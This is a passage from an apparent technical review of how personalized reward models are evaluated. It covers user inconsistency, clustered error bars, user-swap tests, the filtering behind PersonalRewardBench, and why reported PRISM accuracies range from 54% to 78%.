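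Inconsistent users also make the difference between two models look smaller. If a model predicts a share $a$ of settled preferences correctly, its measured accuracy is $a(1-e) + (1-a)e$, so any real improvement is multiplied by $1-2e$. With $e$ at 20%, which corresponds to 68% repeatability, a real gain of five points is measured as three. Errors in training labels lower accuracy less because they partly average out. When Wu reversed 10% of the training labels, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

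### Why most datasets supply neither number

In Chatbot Arena and PRISM, normally only one person judges each pair, and only once. With a single judge, $p_i$ is either 0 or 1, so the formula for the floor gives a meaningless 100%. A single choice also can't show whether the person would make it again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that in most widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

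PRISM contains some accidental repeats, where a participant rated nearly identical exchanges. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 such pairs, and in 136 of them the two ratings were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. But these are ratings of single answers, and a participant whose ratings all drift upwards might still rank two answers the same way.

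Zhang and colleagues had at least ten people judge the answers to each shared prompt in Community Alignment, and these judgments can supply a floor. Annotators chose the best of four answers, so we can't tell whether someone who picked C prefers A or B. Only those who picked A or B count towards that pair.

High agreement between groups does not establish a ceiling on accuracy. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertisements in chatbot answers, split its annotations into random halves and found that average preferences in the two halves matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97. Averages can be that stable even when each person's choices are erratic, and the study warns against treating the number as a limit on human performance.

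In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) define the "room for personalization" as the gap between a non-personalized model's score and the consistency of users' own choices. They had a consistency figure only for artificial users, who are perfectly consistent by construction. Their table has a question mark for the real annotators of Reddit summaries. They suggest that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9, citing the reliability coefficients that survey researchers aim for. But such a coefficient doesn't measure the share of choices people would repeat, so it can't serve as a ceiling on accuracy.

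In practice, then, researchers use a trained global model as a stand-in for the floor and leave the ceiling unknown.

### Averaging over pairs or over users

In a test with one user who has 200 pairs and nine users who have five each, a model might predict 80% of the first user's choices and 50% of everyone else's, which is no better than chance. Averaging over pairs gives the share of all predictions that were right, (160 + 22.5)/245, or 74.5%. Averaging over users gives the accuracy for the average user, (80 + 9 × 50)/10, or 53%.

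Papers often don't highlight which average they use. Lee and colleagues average over test pairs, then compute their "Overall" score as the unweighted mean of the seen and unseen scores, regardless of how many users are in each group. The choice of average matters less on PRISM, where Eldagla and colleagues had between 8 and 32 held-out pairs per user. Their training objective also pools all pairs, so users with more pairs have more influence on the shared part of the model as well as on the score.

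### Uncertainty when pairs cluster by user

The usual margin of error for a percentage assumes independent observations. Two pairs from Ana are not independent, because if the model misunderstands her taste it will tend to get both wrong. With $m$ pairs per user and a correlation of $\rho$ between the model's successes on two pairs from the same user, the variance of the accuracy grows by a factor of

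$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Eldagla and colleagues' PRISM test set has 15,754 pairs from 1,029 users, with a median of 15 each. With 15 pairs per user and a correlation of 0.05 between pairs from the same user, the variance of the accuracy figure is 1.7 times what the usual formula gives. The interval's width grows with the square root of that factor, 1.30, so the interval should be about 30% wider. For an accuracy of 60%, the margin of error would rise from 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points. At the same correlation, a dataset with 45 test pairs per user would need an interval about 80% wider than the usual formula gives.

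Since the correlation is rarely known in advance, it is simpler to resample users. The researcher draws users at random with replacement, keeps all the pairs from each user drawn, and recalculates the accuracy. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) similarly resamples groups of comparisons that share a student and a question. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a chatbot should apply a stored preference, resamples pairs of related situations.

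Many papers instead report the spread over several random seeds. If the test users stay the same, that spread shows how much retraining changes the score, but not how much different users would change it, which is usually the larger worry.

### Comparing two models on the same pairs

Suppose model A scores 62% and model B 60% on the same 1,000 pairs. If the scores came from separate samples, the margin of error on the difference would be 4.3 points, and A's lead could easily be due to chance. But the models agree on most pairs, and those pairs can't favor either one. If A alone is right on 60 pairs and B alone on 40, the margin of error is 2.0 points. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur just under 5% of the time, according to McNemar's test, a standard test for such counts.

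McNemar's test also assumes independent pairs. When pairs cluster by user, the researcher can calculate the difference between the models for each user and then test whether those differences tend to be positive. He et al. did this with 21 annotators per task. Examples of an annotator's past judgments and reasoning raised accuracy by 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 points on helpfulness. The helpfulness gain was smaller but had stronger statistical support (p = 0.008 against 0.046) because it was more even across annotators. Both p-values somewhat overstate the evidence, since this setup performed best of the 64 they tried on the same test items. The average gains over all 64 were 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness.

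### The user-swap test

A personalized model can beat a global one for reasons that have nothing to do with the user. It may have more parameters, or the example choices in its prompt may teach it what kind of task it faces. The user-swap test removes these advantages. The researcher scores the model on Ana's target set twice, once with Ana's information and once with Ben's, and changes nothing else. Averaged over $U$ users and all possible swaps, the result is

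$$\text{Swap gain} = \frac{1}{U}\sum_{u}\left[\text{Acc}_u(\text{own}) - \frac{1}{U-1}\sum_{v \neq u}\text{Acc}_u(v)\right]$$

where $\text{Acc}_u(v)$ is the accuracy on user $u$'s pairs with user $v$'s information. If the model benefits only from having some examples, Ben's will do as well as Ana's and the gain will be zero. Eldagla and colleagues swap in one random user, while He and colleagues, whose "cross-evaluator control" showed a gain of three to four points, average over the other annotators of the same item.

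The swap gain can overstate how much personalization improves on a global model. Suppose that in a large population, 90% of users always prefer short answers and 10% always prefer long ones, and that a model learns each user's taste perfectly. The model scores 100% with the right user's information but 82% with a random other user's, because two users share a taste with probability 0.9² + 0.1². A global model that always picks the short answer scores 90%. The swap gain is 18 points, but personalization improves on the global model by only 10, because using the wrong user's information is less accurate than using none. A study should therefore report all three accuracies.

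A positive swap gain also doesn't prove that the model has learned a user's taste in answers. If the test has a "neutral" button and Ana presses it often, her examples may reveal only that habit. He et al. guarded against this by showing the model equal numbers of neutral and non-neutral examples where possible. The habit is informative, however, since always predicting an annotator's most frequent label worked about as well as their method did on average.

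### Ties and near-ties

Pairwise accuracy doesn't account for "about the same" judgments, so most researchers drop ties, and many also drop close calls. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 usable judgments were ties. The researchers also excluded every "slightly better" judgment because participants rarely repeated those choices. This left 291 pairs for testing, about a third of the usable judgments, and the reward model correctly predicted the preferred response in 72.8% of them.

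Excluding the 382 "slightly better" pairs is reasonable because near-random labels mostly add noise, but it changes what the score means. If the same model were right on 55% of those pairs, its accuracy on all stated preferences would be 63%. Differences in filtering also make comparisons between papers unreliable. Ryan and colleagues filtered PRISM's ratings differently from Lee and colleagues, so their tests have different ceilings and probably different floors.

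Dropping ties can also leave some people underrepresented in the test set. He and colleagues kept "neutral" as a third label, and annotators chose it in 44% of harmlessness judgments and 31% of helpfulness judgments. The more often an annotator chose it on the helpfulness task, the less accurately the models predicted that annotator's judgments (a correlation of −0.89). If the neutral judgments had been dropped, the annotators who were hardest to predict would have supplied the fewest test pairs. Random guessing scores 33% with three labels and 50% with two, so an accuracy of 56% on three labels isn't worse than 60% on two.

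### The worst-served users

A model can have good average accuracy and still do very badly for some users. One dataset in Dong and colleagues' study uses eight reward models as artificial users. The majority's choice matched a user's own choice between 33% and 93% of the time, depending on the user. For the user at 33%, even the best global model would do worse than a coin toss. Cai and colleagues argue that training for average performance makes a model fit such users poorly, and their method gives more weight to users for whom the model's loss is high.

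Finding the worst-served users in real data is difficult because some users score low by chance. If a model is 60% accurate for everyone and each user has 15 test pairs, about one user in ten will score 40% or lower. A list of the lowest scorers on PRISM would therefore include some users who were only unlucky. One remedy is to identify low scorers using half of each user's test pairs and measure their accuracy on the other half.

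Several results suggest that models do worst for people with unusual opinions. In He and colleagues' study, annotators who disagreed more with the others were harder to predict on both tasks. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found the same pattern for models that predict individual annotators' opinions of texts, and found no significant benefit from more training data from an annotator. The paper interprets this as a bias towards people with popular opinions. That may be right, but annotators who click carelessly will also disagree with others and be hard to predict, and no model could do much better for them.

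Asking users the same questions again can help distinguish model error from user inconsistency. In Balepur and colleagues' follow-up, the agreement between users' old and new choices ranged from 0.43 for one user to 0.95 for another. GPT-5 predicted the less consistent users' choices better than their own second choices did, but it was much less accurate than the second choices of some of the most consistent users. A low score is a failure of the model if the user is consistent, but for the user at 0.43 it may be close to the best any model could achieve.

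## Benchmarks built from the recorded choices of real users

Chatbot Arena and PRISM record the choices of real users, but the raw data are a poor test of personalization. Most Chatbot Arena users judged too few pairs, and in many pairs almost anyone would prefer the same answer. To build PersonalRewardBench, Ryan and colleagues kept only the users and pairs from both datasets that seemed most useful for testing personalization. This left 131 of 13,383 Chatbot Arena users and 723 people from PRISM.

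### Building PersonalRewardBench

The first of three filters drops users with fewer than five preference pairs, because they have too few to form both a context set and a target set. On Chatbot Arena, this leaves 7.5% of the users, who contributed 31% of the pairs. The filter removes few PRISM participants because they were paid to hold several conversations each.

The second filter keeps pairs on which reasonable people could disagree. Many Chatbot Arena visitors test the models with trivia or trick questions, which reveal little about taste. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, applies the filter. It would keep "Explain gravity to a 5-year-old" but remove "What is 2+2?", and it also removes pairs in which one of the answers is factually wrong. Ryan and colleagues labeled 100 Chatbot Arena examples by hand to tune the filter, and its accuracy, measured against their own labels, rose from 77%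 to 83%.

In the last filter, five LLM judges (GPT-4o-mini, two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B) choose between the two answers, once in each order. If all five agree, the filter removes the pair. Ryan and colleagues reason that in that case one answer must be obviously better, and that a user who picked the other probably made a mistake or was being contrary.

| Stage | Chatbot Arena pairs (users) | PRISM pairs (users) |
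|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Personalizable pairs | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Pairs that divide the judges | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

Two of the PRISM entries are doubtful. The starting figure of 68,371 probably counts answers rather than pairs, because *PEARL* (2026), a study of response selection, gives the same number for PRISM's rated answers. The final count of users is 720 in this breakdown but 723 elsewhere in the paper, including the split.

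### What the filters do to the score

The last filter removes pairs on which all the LLM judges agree, which by construction pushes their accuracy towards 50%. Suppose five judges see 100 pairs. They all agree on 60 and match the user's choice on 45 of those. They are divided on the other 40, where the average judge is right half the time. Before the filter, the average judge scores (45 + 20)/100, or 65%. Afterwards only the 40 divided pairs remain, so the average score falls to 50%, although neither the judges nor the users have changed.

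The judges' average accuracy can differ from 50%. For example, if they always split four to one and the majority is right 60% of the time, their average accuracy is 56%. Other language models are likely to struggle on the same pairs to the extent that they judge like these five.

The paper doesn't make clear whether Ryan and colleagues removed every pair on which the judges agreed, or only the pairs they all got right. It describes the removed pairs as "too obvious or adversarial", which suggests that the judges could agree on the right or the wrong answer. But it also describes them as "100% accurate", which suggests that only the pairs they all got right were removed. In the example, removing only those would leave 55 pairs, of which the average judge gets 20 right, or 36%. Judges on the actual benchmark mostly score somewhat above 50%, so Ryan and colleagues probably also removed the pairs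 that all the judges got wrong.

Filtering out both kinds removes some mistakes, but it also removes choices that reflect the unusual tastes a personalized model is supposed to predict. If all five judges prefer the six-step answer about the wine stain and Ana picks the one-liner, the filter deletes her choice as a likely mistake, even if it reflects her taste.

Language model judges can also disagree about pairs on which people agree, perhaps because the two answers are almost equally good or because position bias sways some judges more than others. Ryan and colleagues couldn't check whether people disagreed too, since few pairs had more than one human judge. With the shared prompts in Community Alignment, a researcher could select pairs by human disagreement instead of model disagreement.

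The filters also favor active users. The Chatbot Arena users who remain returned to a model-testing site several times and asked open-ended questions, so they differ even from the site's other visitors. *Personalized Benchmarking*, by Garbacea, Wang and Tan, has the same limitation. It uses the same dataset to rank chatbots separately for each of 115 active users.

### How the benchmark divides users

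Ryan and colleagues split the data by user, with 40% of users in training, 10% in validation and 50% in test. They made this split after the first filter, so the later filters changed the proportions.

| | Training users | Validation users | Test users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 23 (18%) | 19 (15%) | 89 (68%) |
| PRISM | 280 (39%) | 65 (9%) | 378 (52%) |

Each user's data is split chronologically. The first half is for learning and the next 20% is for checking what the model has learned. These two parts form the context set, and the last 30% is the target set. A typical Chatbot Arena user has only seven pairs, which leaves about two for the target set. A typical PRISM user has 22 pairs, which leaves about seven, but several of those may come from the same conversation.

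The Chatbot Arena part of the test is therefore small. The accuracies that Ryan and colleagues report for their trained models are consistent with a total of 284 target pairs, and their 95% intervals are about plus or minus five percentage points. The width of the PRISM intervals implies about 3,000 pairs.

### Trained models on the benchmark

Ryan and colleagues compared three personalized methods with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model that had no information about the user. The first, VPL (variational preference learning), is vector-based, and the second, PAL, is prototype-based. The third, GPO (Group Preference Optimization), feeds numerical representations of the user's past pairs into a small network that predicts the next choice. All four build on Llama models with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters, but VPL and PAL needed too much memory at the largest size.

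| Accuracy with 3B / 8B / 70B models | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, unpersonalized | 69.0 / 68.3 / 71.5% | 61.7 / 64.3 / 63.5% |
| GPO | 53.9 / 56.7 / 58.1% | 55.3 / 56.5 / 55.7% |
| VPL | 56.7 / 54.9 / – | 58.3 / 58.2 / – |
| PAL | 60.6 / 56.7 / – | 56.8 / 54.2 / – |

The unpersonalized model scored highest at every size on both datasets, reaching at best 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 64.3% on PRISM. These results also show that the filters left some preferences that a global model can predict. Pairs that divide LLM judges can still have an answer that most people prefer, and a model trained on human choices can learn to recognize it.

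The comparison is much weaker evidence about the value of personalization, because the models learned from very different amounts of data. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't need a context set, so Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered datasets, leaving out only the test users' target sets. That gave it about 23,000 training examples from Chatbot Arena and 43,500 from PRISM. The personalized methods learned only from the filtered users. At the benchmark's average number of pairs per user, the 23 Chatbot Arena training users would supply about 235 pairs, and the 280 PRISM users about 6,500.

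So the unpersonalized model had roughly a hundred times as much training data as the personalized methods on Chatbot Arena and seven times as much on PRISM. Its lead over the best personalized method was also larger on Chatbot Arena (8 to 13 points, depending on model size) than on PRISM (3 to 8 points), as one would expect if the extra data explained much of the lead. Twenty-three people is also a very small sample for learning how tastes vary.

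On PRISM, pairs from one ranking may also have leaked between the training and test sets. If the judges were divided on only one pair from a turn, that pair could enter a test user's target set while the others returned to training with the unfiltered data. Ryan and colleagues don't say whether they kept whole turns out of training.

A fairer test compares the same Bradley–Terry model with and without user information. Adding personas from the SynthesizeMe method, with or without examples of past choices, changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +1.4 percentage points. The best Chatbot Arena result rose from 71.5% to 72.2%, or two more correct pairs out of 284.

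### P-GenRM

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports what appear to be the highest scores on PersonalRewardBench so far. P-GenRM is a generative reward model, meaning it writes an analysis before scoring each answer. It uses the new prompt, the two answers and three of the user's earlier choices to write a persona and a list of weighted criteria, then scores the answers against the criteria.

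The criteria can change with the topic. When one PRISM user asked for music recommendations, 10 of the 100 points went to creativity and depth and another 10 to breadth of ideas. When the same user asked whether people are responsible for immoral actions, neither criterion was used, and 15 points went to philosophical engagement. A fixed persona would have to use one description for both situations.

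Training has three stages:

1. **Imitation.** OpenAI's o3 model writes example analyses. The researchers filter these, and a Llama model learns to write similar ones.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes its own analyses and earns one point when the answer the user chose gets the higher score. It can earn up to half a point more if an LLM judge finds that the analysis covers the user's preferences, either as the user stated them or as a language model inferred them.
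3. **Harder pairs.** The share of difficult pairs gradually rises, and only the correctness of the prediction counts.

After training, P-GenRM can improve a prediction by scoring the same answers several times and averaging the scores. It can also use data from similar users. It groups users into 50 prototypes by their inferred preferences. For a new prediction, it finds the most similar users in the same group, scores the answers as if for each of them, and adds their average score to the user's own.

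| Version of the 8B model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before training | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| After imitation | 66.8% | 57.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 71.1% | 63.8% |
| After harder pairs | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| With 16 scorings for the user and 8 for similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

When Zhang, Lin and colleagues reran earlier 8B models, the best scores were 69.8% on Chatbot Arena and 63.3% on PRISM. P-GenRM beat these by 2.9 and 2.1 points with a single scoring, and by 6.1 and 4.8 points with averaging. The single-scoring lead on Chatbot Arena could easily be chance, since both results have standard errors of about two points. The evidence on PRISM is firmer. A 70B version of P-GenRM scored 73.4% and 66.2% without averaging, so averaging improved the 8B model's scores more than increasing its size to 70B did.

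Part of the gain seems to depend on the user's own history. P-GenRM got 73.6% on Chatbot Arena and 65.8% on PRISM with eight scorings based on the user's choices, but 66.9% and 57.7% with eight based only on similar users' choices. This resembles a demanding user-swap test, because the substitutes were chosen for their similarity. Like other such tests, it can overstate the benefit of the user's own history, because using someone else's history can be worse than using none. On PRISM, an unpersonalized Bradley–Terry model scored 63.3%, higher than P-GenRM with similar users' choices. Compared with that model, the gain from the user's own history is at most about 2.5 points rather than eight, and it may include benefits of P-GenRM's different design.

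P-GenRM's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose unevenly with the number of past choices it was given. With one choice, it scored 59.8%, well below the unpersonalized model's 67.2%. Two choices raised it to 64.6% and three to 72.7%, but a fourth added nothing. Zhang, Lin and colleagues argue that at least three choices are needed to show a consistent pattern. That might explain a gradual improvement, but not why the third choice added eight points and the fourth none. The dataset is small, so some of the jump could be due to chance.

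The two papers may also have scored different target sets. P-GenRM's PRISM results by user group cover about 7,700 pairs in total, more than twice the number that Ryan and colleagues' intervals imply. The rerun baselines make comparisons within the P-GenRM paper reasonably safe, but comparing its scores directly with Ryan and colleagues' is riskier.

### Why "PRISM accuracy" ranges from 54% to 78%

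Outside the benchmark, studies choose their own pairs from PRISM, and their scores vary much more. Ryan and colleagues report 54% for a prompted judge, and Eldagla and colleagues report 63% for a trained model. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) reports 73%, and *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports 78%. Personalization explains very little of this range, because three of the four models had no information about the user and the 73% model had only demographic details.

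| Accuracy | Study | Pairs | Users tested | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | Ryan and colleagues | About 3,000 that divided five judges | 378, unseen | Llama 3.3 70B, prompted |
| 63% | Eldagla and colleagues | 15,754 | 1,029, seen | One scoring rule trained on a frozen 8B reward model |
| 73% | Dong, Hu and Collier | About 1,000 from opening turns | Not stated | GPT-4, prompted with demographics |
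| 78% | Rezk and colleagues | A subset, apparently 139 | 139, unseen | Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned |

The judge behind the 54% figure, Llama 3.3 70B, was also one of the five models that selected the pairs, so the filter removed every pair on which it agreed with the other four. The P-GenRM paper gives a rough idea of the filter's effect on a different judge, OpenAI's o3. With no user information, o3 scored 56.3% on the filtered PRISM data and 62.4% on a 15% sample of PRISM. The paper doesn't say whether that sample had been filtered. If it hadn't, the filter lowered o3's score by about six points.

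Trained global models score about 63% on several versions of PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues set no minimum number of pairs per user and held out pairs from people whose other choices were in training. *PEBS* (2026), a study of how to calibrate reward models to individual raters, instead held out all 5,402 pairs from 278 users. A fine-tuned 7B model scored 64.0% on those pairs, about three points more than a 0.5B version. Cai and colleagues' global model scored 64.4%, and Ryan and colleagues' scored 64.3% on the filtered pairs.

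That last result suggests that the judge filter barely lowers trained models' scores, although no study has scored the same model on both versions. If the filter does have little effect on them, PersonalRewardBench exaggerates the advantage of trained models over prompted judges, because it selects pairs on which the judges do poorly.

Dong, Hu and Collier, who reported 73%, probably used much easier pairs. They took the first 1,000 samples and kept only the opening turn of each conversation. In PRISM, only the opening answers come from different models, so they tend to differ more in quality than later ones. Some are extremely poor. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which compares PRISM participants' stated priorities with their ratings, excluded 670 answers of fewer than three words, most of them one-word outputs from a single model.

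Dong, Hu and Collier also dropped pairs rated within 10 points of each other, answers written by the judge model, and refusals to answer. They dropped refusals because people usually rate them low, so this may have removed some easy pairs. They report that the better answer is often clear regardless of who the user is, and the judge was 68.5% accurate without the demographic details. The caption to that result names Cohere's Command R+, but the accompanying scores with demographics match GPT-4's, so the caption is probably wrong. If it is, demographics account for about four points of the 73%, and most of the 19-point difference from Ryan and colleagues' judge comes from the pairs and the choice of model.

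*PEARL* filters PRISM even more strictly, keeping only turns with four answers and a gap of more than 30% of the scale between the highest and lowest ratings. This leaves 5,011 of 27,151 turns.

The **78%** from Rezk and colleagues is the hardest figure to explain, because it comes from the smallest model. *PEBS* used a model of the same size and family, also trained on PRISM and tested on new users, and got about 61%. Rezk and colleagues had 1,232 training users with an average of 22 pairs each, which isn't an unusual amount of data. They don't explain how they turned ratings into pairs. If they kept only pairs with a large difference in ratings, for example, their test would be easier.

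They say they scored only a subset of the test data because another measurement on the same pairs was expensive. They don't give the subset's size, but all eight accuracies they report for it correspond to whole numbers of correct predictions out of 417. That fits three runs on 139 pairs, with one pair per test user. If there were 139 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 78% accuracy is about 71% to 85%. Chance could account for a few points of the difference from *PEBS*, but probably not all 17.

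## Does knowing the user improve prediction?

In published evaluations of four recent methods, personalization raised accuracy on held-out pairs, but a more recent study found no measurable improvement. The four evaluations compared a personalized model with a separately trained global one, while the later study deleted the user-specific part of a personalized model and scored what remained. The later study's test is stricter because nothing else about the model changes.

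### Four methods that report gains

All four methods give each user their own weights on a few shared reward functions. They differ mainly in how they find the weights.

*LoRe*, by Bose and colleagues, fits each user's weights separately. It adapts an idea from recommender systems, which approximate a table of every user's score for every item as the product of two much smaller tables, one of user weights and one of item features. There are too many possible chatbot answers to list in a table, so *LoRe* computes the features from a pretrained reward model's internal representation of the prompt and answer.

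Cai and colleagues' method, Meta Reward Modeling, uses the same starting weights for every user. During training, it adjusts them to fit 10% of a user's training pairs and measures the error on the other 90%. It then changes both the starting weights and the shared functions so that the next adjustment will work better.

Variational Reward Factorization, by Lee and colleagues, estimates the uncertainty in its estimate of each user's tastes. It turns every past choice into a range of possible tastes and combines the ranges, with narrower ones counting more. The user's weights on the shared functions then depend on how close the combined range is to each of 8 or 12 typical tastes. When the shared functions give conflicting predictions for a pair, the predicted probability moves towards 50%.

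*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also trains on answers that nobody has judged. The model first learns from a user's choices, then predicts which unjudged answers the user would like or dislike, and trains on its confident predictions. This requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but the rejected answer to the first prompt scores far higher than the chosen answer to the second. *PerSPL* therefore pushes the average score of each pair towards zero.

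### Gains on real users

The table compares each method with the global model from the same study. Each cell gives the figure for seen users, then for unseen users. The *LoRe* figures come from a rerun by Cai and colleagues because the original code had a preprocessing fault.

| Method | Dataset | Users | Pairs per user to learn from | Global model | Personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
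| *LoRe* | PRISM | about 643 / 643 | half of each user's data | 64.3 / 64.2% | 63.0 / 63.1% |
| *LoRe* | Reddit summaries | 20 / 20 | 100 / 50 | 67.8 / 67.8% | 68.1 / 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | PRISM | about 643 / 643 | half of each user's data | 64.3 / 64.2% | 64.8 / 64.9% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Reddit summaries | 20 / 20 | 100 / 50 | 67.8 / 67.8% | 68.7 / 69.0% |
| Variational Reward Factorization | PRISM | 623 / 623 | 9 / 10 | 60.0 / 60.2% | 62.1 / 61.6% |
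| Variational Reward Factorization | Reddit summaries | 20 / 20 | 150 / 50 | 61.5 / 60.4% | 63.3 / 62.4% |
| *PerSPL* | Reddit summaries | 20 / 20 | 100 / 50 | 63.2 / 64.3% | 70.7 / 70.1% |
| *PerSPL* | Chatbot Arena | 19 / 19 | 25 / 12 | 80.3 / 78.1% | 83.0 / 81.0% |

Most of the gains are between half a point and three points. Meta Reward Modeling scored slightly higher, 65.3% on PRISM, when Cai and colleagues built it on a newer pretrained reward model. The table gives its score with the older model because their global model used that one too.

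Much of the largest gain, on Reddit summaries, comes from a weak baseline. Xu and colleagues' global model did slightly worse than the pretrained reward model it was built on, which scored about 64.5% with no further training. The global model's accuracy also varied by four or five points between random seeds. Cai and colleagues got 67.8% from a global model on the same dataset, with the same numbers of users and pairs and an older pretrained model. Compared with that result, *PerSPL*'s lead would be two to three points instead of six to eight.

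Tuning can matter as much as the method. Without its two additions, *PerSPL* has the same scoring architecture as *LoRe* and learns from the same labeled pairs, but it scored 69.5% on seen Reddit users and 69.7% on unseen ones, compared with 65.3% and 68.4% for *LoRe*. The unjudged answers added 1.3 points for seen users and 0.6 for unseen ones. With 150 labeled pairs per seen user, they added 1.8 points for seen users and nothing for unseen ones.

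The Chatbot Arena result comes from 38 people and 571 test pairs, so the average lead of 2.8 points over the global model is about 16 pairs. Xu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.8 to 3.2 points for the lead over *LoRe*, but it reflects only five random seeds, each reshuffling the same 38 people between the seen and unseen groups.

Two ablations, which test a method with one component removed or replaced, suggest where the gains come from. Meta Reward Modeling scored 63.1% on PRISM without its learned starting weights, about a point below the global model. Variational Reward Factorization fell to 58.2% when Lee and colleagues replaced its uncertainty-adjusted loss with the ordinary one, about two points below their global model. In both cases, fitting weights to individuals made predictions worse without these safeguards, so much of the safeguards' benefit may come from limiting that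 damage.

Both methods also outperform their rivals most clearly when a user has supplied very little data. On PRISM, Variational Reward Factorization's lead over *PAL*, its closest rival, was largest (1.9 points) with a single past choice. One choice is little evidence about a person, so much of that lead probably comes from better shared functions. The results for Meta Reward Modeling also suggest this. With one shared function, it makes the same predictions for everyone with a positive weight, yet its accuracy rose only slightly with a second function and hardly at all with more.

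Accuracy is also about the same for seen and unseen users, even where the seen users supplied two or three times as many pairs. If knowing the user helped much, users with more data should be easier to predict.

Variational Reward Factorization did improve calibration, which accuracy doesn't measure. On PRISM, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the global model. The global model could probably make up part of this difference if all its confidence scores were lowered, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

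### Gains on simulated users

The gains are larger and clearer on artificial users. In the benchmark *PersonalLLM* (2024), each user is a weighted mixture of ten existing reward models. Xu and colleagues built similar users from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. Each user weights those ratings differently. The table shows accuracy on unseen users.

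| Study | Simulated users | Seen / unseen users | Global model | *LoRe* | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | *PersonalLLM*, most diverse | 1,000 / 1,000 | 90.5% | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | *PersonalLLM*, most diverse | 100 / 100 | 81.8% | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | HelpSteer2, less diverse | 50 / 50 | 63.2% | 70.1% | 71.2% |

Lee and colleagues also varied how much the users differ. Their method beat the global model by 4.9 points in the most diverse population and by 1.9 points in the most uniform one. This is good evidence that the method uses individual differences when they exist.

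Simulated users whose preferences are a weighted sum of reward functions have exactly the structure that all four methods assume, and their preferences never change. A gain on them therefore isn't evidence that real people differ in the same way. Even with simulated users, *LoRe* finished nine points above the global model in one study and two points below it in the other. The studies used different language models and numbers of users, so a gain on simulated users also depends heavily on the setup.

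In a simulation, Xu and colleagues reversed a growing share of the labels. *PerSPL* had its largest lead over Meta Reward Modeling, 6.7 points, when half the labels were reversed. That lead can't reflect better knowledge of users, because at that level the labels carry no information about what anyone prefers.

### Removing the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues designed their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, so that the personal part can be switched off. It splits each user's weights into a population term, $\bar w$, which everyone shares, and a personal deviation, $\delta_u$:

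$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is a list of 4,096 numbers that a frozen reward model uses to represent the prompt and answer, and $V$ converts that list into a few shared scores. Training fits all three sets of parameters together and penalizes large deviations.

In the earlier example, answer A scores 2 on brevity and 0 on detail, and answer B scores 0 on brevity and 2 on detail. With population weights of 0.5 for brevity and 0.6 for detail, A is worth 1.0 and B 1.2, so the model predicts that people choose B. If Ana's deviation is +0.4 for brevity and −0.3 for detail, her weights are 0.9 and 0.3. A is then worth 1.8 to her and B 0.6. Deleting her deviation would turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. If many users have deviations like Ana's, deleting them all should noticeably lower accuracy.

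Knowing the user made almost no difference to prediction on the Community Alignment dataset. Eldagla and colleagues used 200 English-speaking users with a median of 225 pairs each. Their full model predicted about 67% of held-out choices, three points more than the pretrained reward model. Setting each user's deviation from the population to zero lowered accuracy by 0.0007, or about six of the 9,010 test pairs, so nearly all of the three-point improvement came from the population term.

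One possible explanation is that the penalty had shrunk the deviations almost to zero. The tuning procedure had selected the heaviest penalty available, and the fitted users were all very similar to the population. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tried nine penalty strengths, including no penalty, and the deviations made no measurable difference at any of them. The deviations also didn't help when the researchers kept only the 141 users with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250.

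They also tested the model on new users by training it on data from 140 people, freezing the shared parts, and fitting only a deviation for each of 60 others.

| Pairs from each new user | Population term only | With a fitted deviation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 points |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 points |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 points |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 points |

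Adapting to each user never predicted preferences better than treating them as an average person. With five or ten pairs per user, the user-specific deviation mostly fitted noise. The population term, which is the same for every user, beat the pretrained model by 2.9 points on users who were not in the training data.

The result on PRISM was similar, with a user-swap gain of about zero. This is weaker evidence than the tests on Community Alignment, because a heavy penalty makes all users' weights nearly the same, so swapping them changes little.

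### Can the method find preferences that exist?

A null result can mean that there is no effect or that the method can't detect one. Eldagla and colleagues ran two positive controls, which are tests on data to which they had added individual preferences.

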